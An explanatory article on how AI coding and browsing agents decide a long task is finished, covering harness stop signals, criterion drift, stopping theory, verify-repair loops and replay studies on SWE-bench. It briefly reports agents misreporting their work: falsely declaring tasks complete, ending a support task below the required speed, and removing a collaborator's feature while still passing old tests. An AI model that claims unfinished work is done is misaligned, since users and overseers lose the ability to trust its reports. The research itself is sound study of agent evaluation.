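# How AI agents decide a long task is finished, and whether that standard drifts

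## How an agent decides that its task is finished

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can take actions as well as write text. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot read files, edit them and run commands, while browsing agents click through websites and collect information. In most of these systems, the run ends when the model produces an output that the surrounding software treats as the end. The model therefore needs a standard for what counts as finished, and on a long task it may have to apply that standard hundreds of steps after reading the instructions. The standard may be wrong from the start, or it may start out right and drift during the task, which is much harder to observe.

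### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the context, which is all the text the model can see: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far. The model can run a command only by writing a request, called a tool call, which the harness executes. The harness then adds the result to the context and queries the model again. An agent run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results on one task.

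Anthropic's guide to the loop behind Claude Code gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they all pass. On the fourth, it replies that the bug is fixed, and the harness ends the loop because that reply contains no tool call. The model writes the reply because the tests passed, but the harness does not check the test results.

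A context can hold only so much text, and a long run fills it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then use compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary and the same run continues. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the replacement in Codex as a smaller list of items that represents the conversation so far. Users usually say what "finished" means early in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from that part may not survive. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness re-inserts with every request.

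### What ends a run

In the simplest case, shown in Anthropic's example, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop".

But such a reply doesn't always mean the task is finished. Bolin points out that it may be a follow-up question. The model may also have given up, or announced a next step without taking it. Some harnesses record all of these as success. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lists this ending as "the normal successful termination". *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that in the source code of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a text-only reply gives the run the status FINISHED, which the code defines as having completed the task. The code has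 a separate status, STUCK, for runs that cannot proceed. In the paper's trial of eight models on twelve scenarios, 45.5% of runs under the no-tool-call rule stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have acted, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add.

Other harnesses give the model a stop action, a tool that ends the run, with a name like done() or task_complete. That makes the decision explicit but leaves it with the model. Copilot has both kinds of ending. One event fires whenever the loop stops and means only that the agent is ready for another message; the other fires if the model declares the task complete by calling task_complete. In autopilot mode, where no person is steering, if the loop stops without that call, the harness inserts a message in the user's place with instructions to keep working and not to declare completion while steps remain. Calling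 task_complete still ends the run, even if steps remain. Wang and colleagues give an example from a customer-support benchmark in which the task required a connection of at least 200 Mbps, but the model ended the run by calling done() after the speed was measured at 27.5 Mbps.

The harness can instead determine when the task is finished, based on something other than the model's report. A workflow may end when it reaches a defined final event, a loop may run until an expression is true, or a completion gate may prevent the run from ending until a stated condition holds. The drawback is that somebody has to write the condition for each task.

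A budget can also end a run, without any judgement about the work. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns or the money spent. With a cap of two turns, the test-fixing run above would have ended before the edit. Browser Use, a library for browsing agents, allows 100 steps by default. According to Browser Use's *Response Format*, its tool results can include one flag for being done and a separate one for success. A rule that only checks whether the agent has stopped calling tools can't distinguish the two.

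Normally, the model decides when its task is finished, and the harness accepts that decision. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 relied on a signal from the model: a missing tool call, a stop tool or a marker phrase in the text. Several of these also have a cap as a backstop. Three other frameworks left the decision to the harness, and the documentation for the last was unclear. The researchers picked the frameworks for coverage, so the count doesn't measure market share.

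### The 40-endpoint migration

Suppose a company wants to move a web service to a new software framework. The service has 40 endpoints, which are addresses that each handle one kind of request, such as logging in or fetching an invoice. The old and new frameworks can run side by side, so the endpoints can be moved one at a time. The company asks an agent to migrate all 40 endpoints and keep every existing test passing.

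An agent ends its run when it judges that its stopping criterion has been met. For an endpoint migration, the right criterion is that every endpoint has been migrated and the tests pass. The agent can't use the tests alone to decide when to stop, although they look like the more rigorous part. They pass before it changes anything and, if its work is sound, still pass after it has migrated 12 endpoints or 31.

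A premature stop ends the run while the agent could still do some of the required work. For example, the agent quits after migrating 31 endpoints, although nothing prevents it from migrating the other nine. In a late stop, the agent continues after no such work remains. For example, all 40 endpoints work at step 200, but the agent carries on to step 280, re-reading files and tidying names. A stop is also late if one endpoint depends on a library that the new framework cannot load, and the agent keeps trying to migrate it after the error messages have made this plain. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes similar entries in its catalogue of agent failures, called "premature termination" and "termination miss".

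A false completion is a claim that the task is done when it is not. It often accompanies stopping too early, but either can happen without the other. For example, an agent might have 40 items to migrate. If it quits after 31 and reports 31, it has stopped too early but reported truthfully. If it migrates 39, finds that the last one is impossible and reports 40, its claim is false even though it had no feasible work left. If a step limit ends the run at 31, the agent did not decide to stop, so the ending is not evidence of how it judges that a task is finished.

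Late stops are easier to identify afterwards than to avoid at the time. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits immediately, while the other takes 40 more steps to re-run tests and review its changes. Benchmarks give them the same score. The extra steps look wasteful only to someone who already knows that the edit was correct, and the agent doesn't know that. Coding benchmarks score the work with hidden tests that the agent never sees, so during the run it has only self-tests, the checks that it chooses and runs on its own work. In the migration, a self-test might send the same request to the old and new versions of an endpoint and compare the answers, while an outside evaluator might use a hidden test to confirm that each endpoint runs on the new framework. Some checking after the last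 edit is reasonable because the agent doesn't know whether its work is correct.

### Drift and the things that resemble it

Criterion drift occurs when an agent's stopping criterion changes during a run without new instructions or relevant new information to justify the change. It could happen in the migration in at least three ways.

The scope can shrink, as when the agent plans to finish all 40 endpoints, refers only to "the main ones" in its notes by step 150, and stops after 28. The check can also weaken. For the first ten endpoints, the agent runs an end-to-end check by starting the service, sending a real request and inspecting the answer, but for the last ten it accepts code that compiles. Drift is hardest to see when the wording of the rule stays the same but the agent accepts less evidence that the rule has been met. For example, when a test times out at endpoint 5, the agent refuses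 to count the endpoint as done until it knows why, but when the same thing happens at endpoint 36, it notes that the failure is probably unrelated and moves on.

Asking the agent to repeat its instructions would not expose that last form. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tests models as they develop an idea over several turns. Its "knows-but-violates" rate counts the runs in which a model breaks or stretches a constraint that it can still restate accurately.

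Drift can also make an agent stricter. If it decides at endpoint 30, unprompted, that every endpoint now needs a load test, it will probably stop late. Drift can come from the harness rather than the model. If compaction shortens "all 40 endpoints" to "the endpoints" and the agent then accepts fewer than 40 as complete, the standard has changed without justification.

Criterion mismatch means that an agent's stopping criterion differs from what the task requires, whether or not the criterion changed during the run. An agent that accepted "it compiles" from endpoint 1 onwards has a mismatched criterion but has not drifted. Its finished work may look the same as that of an agent that started carefully and became less careful. The remedies probably differ, since a clearer request at the start should help an agent that misunderstood the task but may do little for one that understood it at first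 and drifted later.

Lack of ability is something else again. An agent may hold firmly to "all 40, tests passing" and be unable to write the code. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, pulled ability and stopping apart in a simulated house, where 20 models had to carry out small tasks, such as switching on a lamp, and then report the outcome. The researchers scored the state of the house separately from the report. Two models reached the goal state in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%. They reached it and also closed with a correct report in 37.1% and 17.4%. One overall success rate would have made the second model look far less capable at the tasks themselves than it was. (Chen and colleagues call carrying on past the goal "post-attainment drift". That is a late stop, and implies no change of standard.)

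"Drift" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with criterion drift. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as an unauthorised shift of the agent's objective, as when an agent leaves the bug it is meant to fix and starts optimising unrelated database queries. An agent with criterion drift keeps working on its assigned task, such as migrating endpoints, but comes to accept fewer or worse migrations as enough. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" for acting on an outdated version of a fact when the current version is in the context. An agent that undid two of its own migrations but still counts 40 as finished fits that description, because its count is wrong while its standard hasn't changed.

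Drift is hardest to distinguish from legitimate revision of the task. If the company writes halfway through that it will retire nine of the endpoints, the agent should stop at 31, and it would be wrong to ignore the message and keep its original standard. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding systems on similar authorised changes, including revised goals, edits by collaborators and outdated evidence. Every system did worse after a change. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67.35% of undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of changed ones. In one case, a different system removed a feature that a collaborator had added during the run but still passed all 39 original tests, so its work met the old standard but not the current one.

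New information is harder to judge than new instructions. Suppose the agent in the migration discovers that nobody has called three of the endpoints for two years. That is relevant, but it is debatable whether the agent may skip those endpoints or only mention them to the user. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats separating acceptable adaptation from goal drift as an unsolved problem, with several candidate measures and no standard one. People revise their standards too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) used the term "criteria drift" for the way people changed or refined their criteria while grading language model outputs, partly because they found out what they wanted only by seeing examples. They were entitled to do so because the criteria were their own, whereas the agent is working to someone else's.

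### What would demonstrate drift

A run that looks like drift is usually weak evidence of it. The agent that investigated a timeout at endpoint 5 and accepted one without investigation at endpoint 36 may have learned in between that such timeouts are harmless. Drift would be demonstrated if the same agent judged the same work differently at different points of a run, with nothing in between that bears on the judgement.

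An agent's standard for finished work drifts if the agent becomes more or less likely to accept the same code, with the same evidence about it, as the run goes on, and no instruction or discovery justifies the change. The standard is mismatched if, at any point in the run, the agent is likely to accept work that falls short of the task or unlikely to accept work that satisfies it. An agent that accepts any code that compiles throughout its run, when the task requires more, has a mismatched standard that hasn't drifted. Checking the work at the end of a run can reveal mismatch, but detecting drift requires measuring how likely the agent is to accept the same work at two or more points in the run.

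Huang and colleagues have already built most of what a drift test needs. They pause a run at one of nine scheduled positions, save its history, files, tools and counters, and restore that state twice, once unchanged and once with a change. A drift test would compare the agent's judgments at different positions instead. The experimenter would save the migration at endpoint 5 and at endpoint 36, insert the same finished endpoint with the same timeout at both points, and record whether the agent accepts it. The work between those points would have to teach the agent nothing about timeouts, because otherwise a changed verdict could reflect learning rather than drift.

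The experiment would also need many repetitions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models compared pairs of answers on 29 tasks, and about 14% of their verdicts changed on an identical re-run. On one question, the rate reached 56% for one of the models. Current agents may well be more consistent, but the experimenter can't interpret a single changed verdict without knowing how often verdicts change when nothing else does.

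*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports a version of this test on people, in which medical examiners scored the same recorded student performances at different places in a sequence. They scored the recordings 6.2% lower when they came late than when they came early, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The examiners had become harsher, since the recordings were the same.

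## What stopping theory predicts about long tasks

Stopping is a decision under uncertainty. At each point an agent can submit what it has, or pay for another step without knowing what the step will bring. It should continue while the expected gain from another step exceeds the cost:

E[V(h′) | h] − V(h) > c

Here h is the history of the run so far, V(h) is the expected value of the work if the agent submits it now, and h′ is the history after one more step. E is the average over that step's possible results, weighted by their probability, and c is the cost of the step, in the same units as V.

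Suppose the agent in the migration has moved all 40 endpoints, and there is a 2% chance that one of them still has a fault that would cost the company $500. A check costs $2 and would certainly expose the fault, which would then be trivial to fix. The expected gain of $10 exceeds the cost, so the agent should run the check. Once other checks have brought the chance down to 0.2%, the expected gain is only $1, so the agent should stop. Stopping can therefore be correct even if a fault turns up later.

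### Looking further than one step

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) studied a general version of the stopping problem, in which a program can run simulations before choosing an action. The program maximises the expected value of its final choice minus a fixed amount c for each simulation. They proved that the best policy runs, on average, no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by c. If knowing for certain whether a patch works would be worth $12 and each test costs $2, the best policy averages at most six tests, though a single run may need more.

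They also showed that a program that looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one piece of evidence. Such a program misses what *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calls the "option value" of continuing.

The rule is simpler when an agent can start over and keep its best result. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses a threshold from economics, where the agent stops once the expected improvement on its best result is no greater than the penalty for another try. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and each try carries a 2-point penalty, the threshold is 80. The threshold stays at 80 even after fifty bad tries, provided the agent knows the spread of scores.

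*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that use tools. Its controller predicts the expected gain from continuing, g = E[max(Y − r, 0) | h], where Y is the score the attempt would reach if it continued and r is the score already in hand. It ends the attempt when g is at or below a fixed threshold. The researchers tested it by truncating recorded runs in a simulated shop, a text-based science laboratory and a text-based household. With up to 15 attempts per task, the controller used 37% to 73% fewer tokens than full runs and kept 95.5% to 98.8% of their quality. However, it learned from complete runs with known scores, and a coding agent scored by hidden tests can't see its score. Researchers have used replays of recorded coding runs to measure how long agents continue after the work is done.

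### When the standard ought to change

The best threshold sometimes changes during a decision. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, studied people who watched a stream of noisy hints, guessed whether the hints pointed up or down, and earned a reward for each correct guess in a limited time. If all the trials are equally hard, the best threshold stays the same throughout a trial. If easy and hard trials are mixed and look alike, a trial that is still undecided after many hints is probably a hard one, so the best threshold may fall, rise or stay level over time, depending on the mix.

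People did adjust in roughly the right direction. But in several of the six experiments they also lowered their threshold when keeping it constant would have been best, though they lost little by it. Criterion drift in an agent would look similar. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, estimated that the threshold fell during a trial in all four of their participants, and fell faster after the experimenters began cancelling some slow trials.

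For an agent with 40 endpoints and a limited budget, this is a reason to accept less certainty about an endpoint that has already taken a lot of work. Each endpoint begins a new decision, so it does not justify checking endpoint 36 less carefully than endpoint 5. A nearly exhausted budget might justify that, but the agent would still have to report what it had left unchecked.

### How a constant error adds up

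Now suppose that the standard never changes but the agent sometimes misapplies it. At every step before the work is done, it has a fixed chance q of wrongly declaring completion. The chance that it gets through n steps without doing so is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one wrong declaration, which ends the run, is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of stopping prematurely at each step, it will stop prematurely in about 9.5% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 200-step tasks, even though its standard for finishing stays the same. More premature stops in longer tasks therefore don't by themselves show drift.

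Drift would require q to change. If q is constant, 9.5% of runs that reach step 180 with work still to do should stop wrongly in the next 20 steps, the same share as in the first 20. A higher share would be better evidence of drift than a count of premature stops, but it would not be conclusive. After 31 endpoints, an agent has much more finished work to mistake for a finished task than it had after three, so it could make more mistakes late in the run without lowering its standard.

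The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about failures in general. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at how AI agents did on 170 tasks of different lengths, using results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve with a shape parameter k. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate and a k below 1 means a falling one, and Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents.

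That inference is invalid because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose q is 0.1% on half of the tasks and 1% on the other half, and never changes within a task. At the first step the average is 0.55%. By step 200 most of the runs on the risky tasks have ended, and the average across all remaining runs is about 0.23%. The agent seems more careful, although its behaviour on each task hasn't changed. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved the general result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6, so the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

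Long tasks can also be harder from the first step. Zhao gave a small model chains of arithmetic in which the 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of the gap to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The model had no tools and didn't have to decide when to stop, but the design would work well for agents. An experimenter could give them tasks that begin identically and differ only in length, then record how often they wrongly declare the task finished up to a fixed checkpoint.

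### What a passing test is worth

Self-tests can be wrong. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are right, and its self-test passes 95% of the right patches and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 57 right patches and 16 wrong ones pass, so a patch that passes is right with probability 57/73, or about 0.78.

If a second, independent test with the same error rates also passed, the probability that the patch is correct would rise from 78% to about 89%. Rerunning the first test adds nothing if it is deterministic, because it would pass again whether the patch was right or wrong. An agent that counted five passes of that test as five separate tests would calculate 99% when the correct figure was still 78%. It could keep a rule such as "stop when 95% sure" throughout the run and still accept a patch that it would have rejected earlier on the same evidence. That would be drift, even though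 the threshold had not changed.

Two different tests may not be independent either. If the agent is wrong about what an invoice should contain, it will probably write the same mistake into both.

A patch that passes is also less likely to be right when the work is harder. If the patch had only a 0.2 chance of being right to begin with, one pass would raise that to about 0.37. So an agent that always stops at the first pass would be right 78% of the time on the easier patches and 37% on the harder ones. If it leaves the difficult endpoints until last, its false completions will cluster near the end of the run. That looks very much like declining care, even though the agent's stopping rule hasn't changed.

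With the same figures, an agent that looks only one test ahead can undervalue testing. Suppose it is 95% sure a patch is correct and will submit anything above 50%. One failed test would lower its confidence to 61%, so it would submit the patch whatever the result, and a single test seems worthless. Two failures would lower its confidence to 12%, so planning for two tests might be worthwhile if tests take little time or compute and a bad patch would do a lot of harm.

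### Loops of checking and repair

An agent that finds a fault will usually try to fix it, and the fix can break something that worked. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, modelled a loop in which one call to a model checks a solution and another rewrites it. Their model has four probabilities:

- ρ₀, that the verifier accepts a wrong solution
- ρ₁, that it rejects a right one
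- α, that a repair turns a wrong solution into a right one
- β, that a repair turns a right solution into a wrong one

They measure the verifier's quality by J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, which is how often it accepts right solutions minus how often it accepts wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong solutions equally often. The self-test above has a J of 0.55.

In each round the verifier votes eight times on the current solution, and the program uses Bayes' rule, as in the patch example, to update b, the probability that the solution is right. The expected gain from one more repair is

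G = (1 − b)α − bβ

The first term of G is the chance of fixing a wrong solution, and the second is the chance of ruining a right one. The program repairs the solution if G is above a threshold τ and otherwise submits it. The experiments set τ to zero, so the program should stop once b reaches α/(α + β). If repairs fix 30% of wrong patches and break 10% of right ones, this threshold is 0.75. The agent should therefore attempt another repair when the patch is at 0.6, but leave it alone after one passed test raises b to 0.78.

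The program has to estimate the four probabilities before it can use the rule. Wu and colleagues estimated α and β from up to 300 labelled examples of solutions before and after repair. They estimated ρ₀ and ρ₁ without labels, by sorting the vote counts into two overlapping groups and treating the group with more acceptances as the correct solutions.

Most of the experiments were deliberately harsh, in that the researchers corrupted the repairing model's copy of the problem while the verifier saw the original. In one case, the first solution correctly gave $75 but got only four of the verifier's eight votes. The repairing model's copy said "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", so it changed the answer to $40, which got six votes.

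The table shows the share of final answers that were right. The reference applies the same stopping rule to the true probabilities instead of the estimates.

| Setting | J | No repair | Five repairs | Estimated rule | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, intact problem | 0.39 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted copy | 0.46 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3-8B, corrupted copy | 0.03 | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.803 |
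| Qwen2.5-7B, tool calls | 0.07 | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.780 |

In the second row, the rule avoided nearly all of the damage from repeated repair, but its lead over making no repairs was within the margin of error. In the Llama row, it did far worse, scoring 0.223 against a reference of 0.803. Leaving every first answer alone also scored 0.803.

The collapse came from bad estimates of the verifier's error rates. The Llama verifier accepted about 39% of right solutions and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes barely separated the two groups. The program estimated from 300 samples that the verifier rejected 7.7% of right solutions, but the true figure was 60.9%. More data had made the estimate worse, since it was 27% with 120 samples. Suppose the program puts the probability that a solution is right at 80%, and the solution then gets three votes out of eight. That probability should stay at about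 80%, because under the true rates the votes are almost no evidence either way. Under the estimated rates, it falls to about 0.2%. The program then orders a repair, and repairs in this setting broke 94% of the right solutions they were applied to.

The estimated rule can work even when J is low. In the tool-call row, J was 0.07, and the rule still matched the reference because errors in the estimates seldom changed the decision. Repair can do harm even with a good verifier. In another experiment with a J of 0.805, five unconditional repairs cut accuracy from 0.727 to 0.097. For weak verifiers, Wu and colleagues propose a cruder rule that needs no estimates and keeps the old solution unless the new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. It restored the Llama result to 0.793.

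The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and worked mostly on school mathematics. The high rates of damage came largely from the corrupted prompts. When the problem was intact, repairs broke only 2% of right solutions, and continuing was worthwhile until the program was about 95% sure a solution was right. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a current coding agent spoils its own work, and trials of separate verifier models are a better guide to how often verifiers err in practice.

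The reasoning about weak checks still applies. Suppose that in the migration, 99% of right endpoints compile, but so do 95% of wrong ones. Compiling then has a J of 0.04 as a check, and passing it raises an agent's belief that an endpoint is right from 60% to only 61%. An agent that relies on this check has almost no information about when to stop, however often it runs it.

The falling value of repairs probably carries over too. With the problem intact, repairs fixed 41.5% of wrong solutions in the first round but only 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were fixed first. An agent with a constant standard should therefore become less willing to attempt repairs as a run goes on. The model fits the migration as a whole less well, because it treats a solution as either right or wrong, and a service with 37 working endpoints and three broken ones is only partly right.

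## Replays of recorded coding runs

After each step of a run, researchers can save the coding agent's patch, which is the full set of its changes to the code so far. When the run is over, they score each distinct patch with hidden tests that the agent never sees. The resulting timeline shows when the work first became correct, whether it stayed correct, and how long the agent carried on.

Researchers can collect the patches by copying them during the run, while the agent waits for the model's next reply, or by running the recorded commands again on a fresh copy of the code, without calling the model. Neither method gives the agent any information about the hidden tests, so the scoring can't influence when it stops.

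The main studies use SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real GitHub issues. The agent gets a code repository and a problem description, and has to write a patch. Some of the hidden tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and should keep passing.

### Correct patches come early

Cim and colleagues used this design to measure how late agents stop. They define "termination lag" as the number of steps between the first patch that passes the hidden tests and the end of the run. An agent whose patch first passes at step 30 and that stops at step 50 has a lag of 20 steps, or 40% of its run.

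The researchers tested five models on three SWE-bench datasets. Verified has 500 Python tasks, Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, and Pro has harder tasks. Most runs used the OpenHands harness, but the researchers repeated one setting in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness that gives the model only a command line. The study focuses mainly on two open models on Verified and Multilingual.

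| Model and dataset | First correct patch (step) | End of run (step) | Share of steps after the correct patch | Correct patch lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 48 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 95 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 54% | 8% |

The steps and shares are medians over solved runs. The last column covers every run that had a correct patch at some point. Two commercial models behaved similarly on Verified, with median shares of 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna, although Luna's share amounted to only six steps. Changing the harness made little difference to Qwen3-Coder, which had a median share of 37% in mini-SWE-agent.

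Among runs that ever reached a correct patch, the agent's first change to the source code already passed the hidden tests in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the setting. Once they had a correct patch, the agents mostly checked their work. They spent 48% to 63% of the remaining steps running tests, writing test scripts and building the project, and another 15% to 29% reading files and searching the repository. Most models rarely edited the source again, though such edits made up 19% of the remaining steps for Seed-OSS on Pro.

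Because of those late edits, between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports five especially clear cases from an earlier set of recorded runs. In each, the agent wrote a patch identical to the benchmark's reference fix and later destroyed it. The five destroyed patches all passed when the researchers submitted them again.

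Cim and colleagues ran each task once and counted steps rather than money spent. Step counts probably understate the cost of stopping late, because the model processes a longer history with each step. For Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, the context grew by a median of 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

### Stopping on the agent's own tests

An agent can't follow the rule "stop at the first correct patch", because it can't see the hidden tests that determine whether a patch is correct. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked how much an agent could save by stopping based on its own test results instead. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They studied one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, and SWE-agent, which has more specialised tools and a review step before submission.

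In mini-SWE-agent, that model ran 18 more commands after its first passing self-test. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs, and in 80% to 87% of the runs the agent then submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, the work after the first pass accounted for 66% of the cost.

The researchers compared two simple rules with letting each run finish. The first-pass rule submits the patch as soon as a self-test passes. The twice-passed rule submits it once self-tests have passed twice in a row on the same patch. The twice-passed rule does less harm, possibly because a second pass shows that the agent had a chance to change the patch and left it alone, even though that pass may add little evidence about the code.

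Replays suit this kind of comparison because a rule that only ends a run can't affect anything that happened before it. The record already contains the patch the agent would have submitted if the rule had stopped it. The rule and the full run also share the same history, so most of the random variation cancels. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point change in the share of issues resolved takes 56 tasks with replays, compared with 1,184 with separate runs. This depends on the replays being faithful. The final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, which supports their accuracy but doesn't confirm every intermediate state.

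The first-pass rule saved 24% to 31% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, but on one set of tasks the share of issues resolved fell by 3.9 percentage points. The twice-passed rule did better on quality, with a drop of 1.0 point and a cost saving of 22.8% in a preregistered replication on 386 new runs. The researchers had decided beforehand that the 95% confidence interval must exclude a loss of more than two points. It did not, so the results support the saving well but do not establish that the rule preserves quality.

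An earlier version of the same analysis had passed that test. Its scoring ignored changes that the agent had staged in Git (marked for the next commit), so some finished patches looked empty. Correcting this changed the estimate from no loss to a loss of 1.0 point. The work was also "preregistered" only in a weak sense, because the plans were recorded in dated internal logs, not in a public registry. The replication used new runs, but of tasks from earlier tests.

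### How much a better rule could save

To find the most such rules could save, Yang and colleagues gave a hypothetical rule access to the hidden tests. It could stop a run only when the agent's own tests passed, and it could never lose a success. This rule would save 25% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent, but at most 5% for the models whose own tests rarely passed. In mini-SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule already captured about 70% of the available saving, so a better rule that waits for the same signal could save little more.

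A hypothetical rule that could stop a run at any point would save far more (75% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent). About half of that saving comes from ending successful runs as soon as the patch is correct, which is often before any self-test has passed. The rest comes from immediately ending the 30% of runs that never succeed.

Stopping runs that seem likely to fail can save money, but it also stops some that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to predict failure from an agent's three most recent actions and their results, and ended a run when the predicted risk was too high. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified, this cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It caught only 5% of the failing runs and stopped 1% of the successful ones. On a harder set of tasks from Pro, the saving rose to 24%, but the monitor also stopped 28% of the runs that would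 have succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same set, it saved 31% and stopped 8% of the successful runs. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on how much an unsolved task matters to the user.

A fixed step limit can't replace judgement about when to stop, because the same limit can help one model and hurt another. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) ran the hidden tests after every action on 19 issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. On the first seven tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna usually finished early, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash often needed more than 16 model calls. Stopping attempts after 16 calls and using the remaining 14 of 30 allowed calls for a fresh start raised Luna's estimated success rate by 2.3 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 42.3.

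### Why the same rule does more harm in one harness

The twice-passed rule lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, but by only 0.3 points across all its runs in mini-SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a short identity.

Let Q be 1 if a patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. In each run, the rule changes the result by Q(patch at the stop) − Q(final patch). This is zero if the rule never fires. It is also zero if the rule fires but the agent would have left the patch as it was. Only runs in which the rule fires and the patch later changes can make a difference. Three quantities then determine the result:

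- r, the share of all runs in which the rule fires
- u, the share of those runs in which the final patch differs from the patch at the stop
- δ, the average of Q(final patch) − Q(patch at the stop) in the runs with a different final patch

δ is the share of changed patches that later work repaired, minus the share that it broke. Averaging over all runs gives the change in the share of issues resolved:

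ΔQ = −r · u · δ

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and the rule fires in 80, so r is 0.8. In 20 of those 80, the agent would have gone on to change the patch, so u is 0.25. Those changes would have fixed five wrong patches, broken one right patch and left the correctness of the other 14 unchanged, so δ is (5 − 1)/20, or 0.2. The formula gives −0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.04, a loss of four percentage points. A direct count agrees, since stopping loses five successes and saves one, a net loss of four in 100 runs.

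In SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule fired in 88% of runs, the patch would have changed in 40% of those, and δ was 0.08. Multiplying these gives a loss of 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the patch would have changed in only 10% of the runs where the rule fired, and δ was 0.07. The rule fired in about 47% of one large set of mini-SWE-agent runs, which gives a loss of roughly 0.3 points.

A late change was therefore worth about the same in both harnesses, but the harnesses differed by a factor of four in how often the agent made one and by a factor of nearly two in how often the rule fired. The model ran the repository's tests 12 to 16 times per run in SWE-agent and 4 to 9 times in mini-SWE-agent, and it was much more likely to act on something afterwards in SWE-agent.

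δ can also be negative. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was −0.18 because later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping at the second pass saved money and raised the share of resolved issues by 0.9 points.

A company could get r and u from its own logs, but it would need trustworthy outside tests to find δ. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each agent's loss using δ from the other agents. The predictions weren't significantly better than a simpler baseline, and they failed for DeepSeek, where δ had the opposite sign.

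### Telling, asking and training an agent to stop

Yang and colleagues tested whether telling an agent to stop sooner would keep it from working too long. They replaced the last step of mini-SWE-agent's standard instructions, which asks the model to test edge cases, with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Cost fell by only 8.4%, and runs became about one step shorter. Adding an external stopping rule to this version saved another 36%, so most of the extra checking didn't come from the edge-case instruction.

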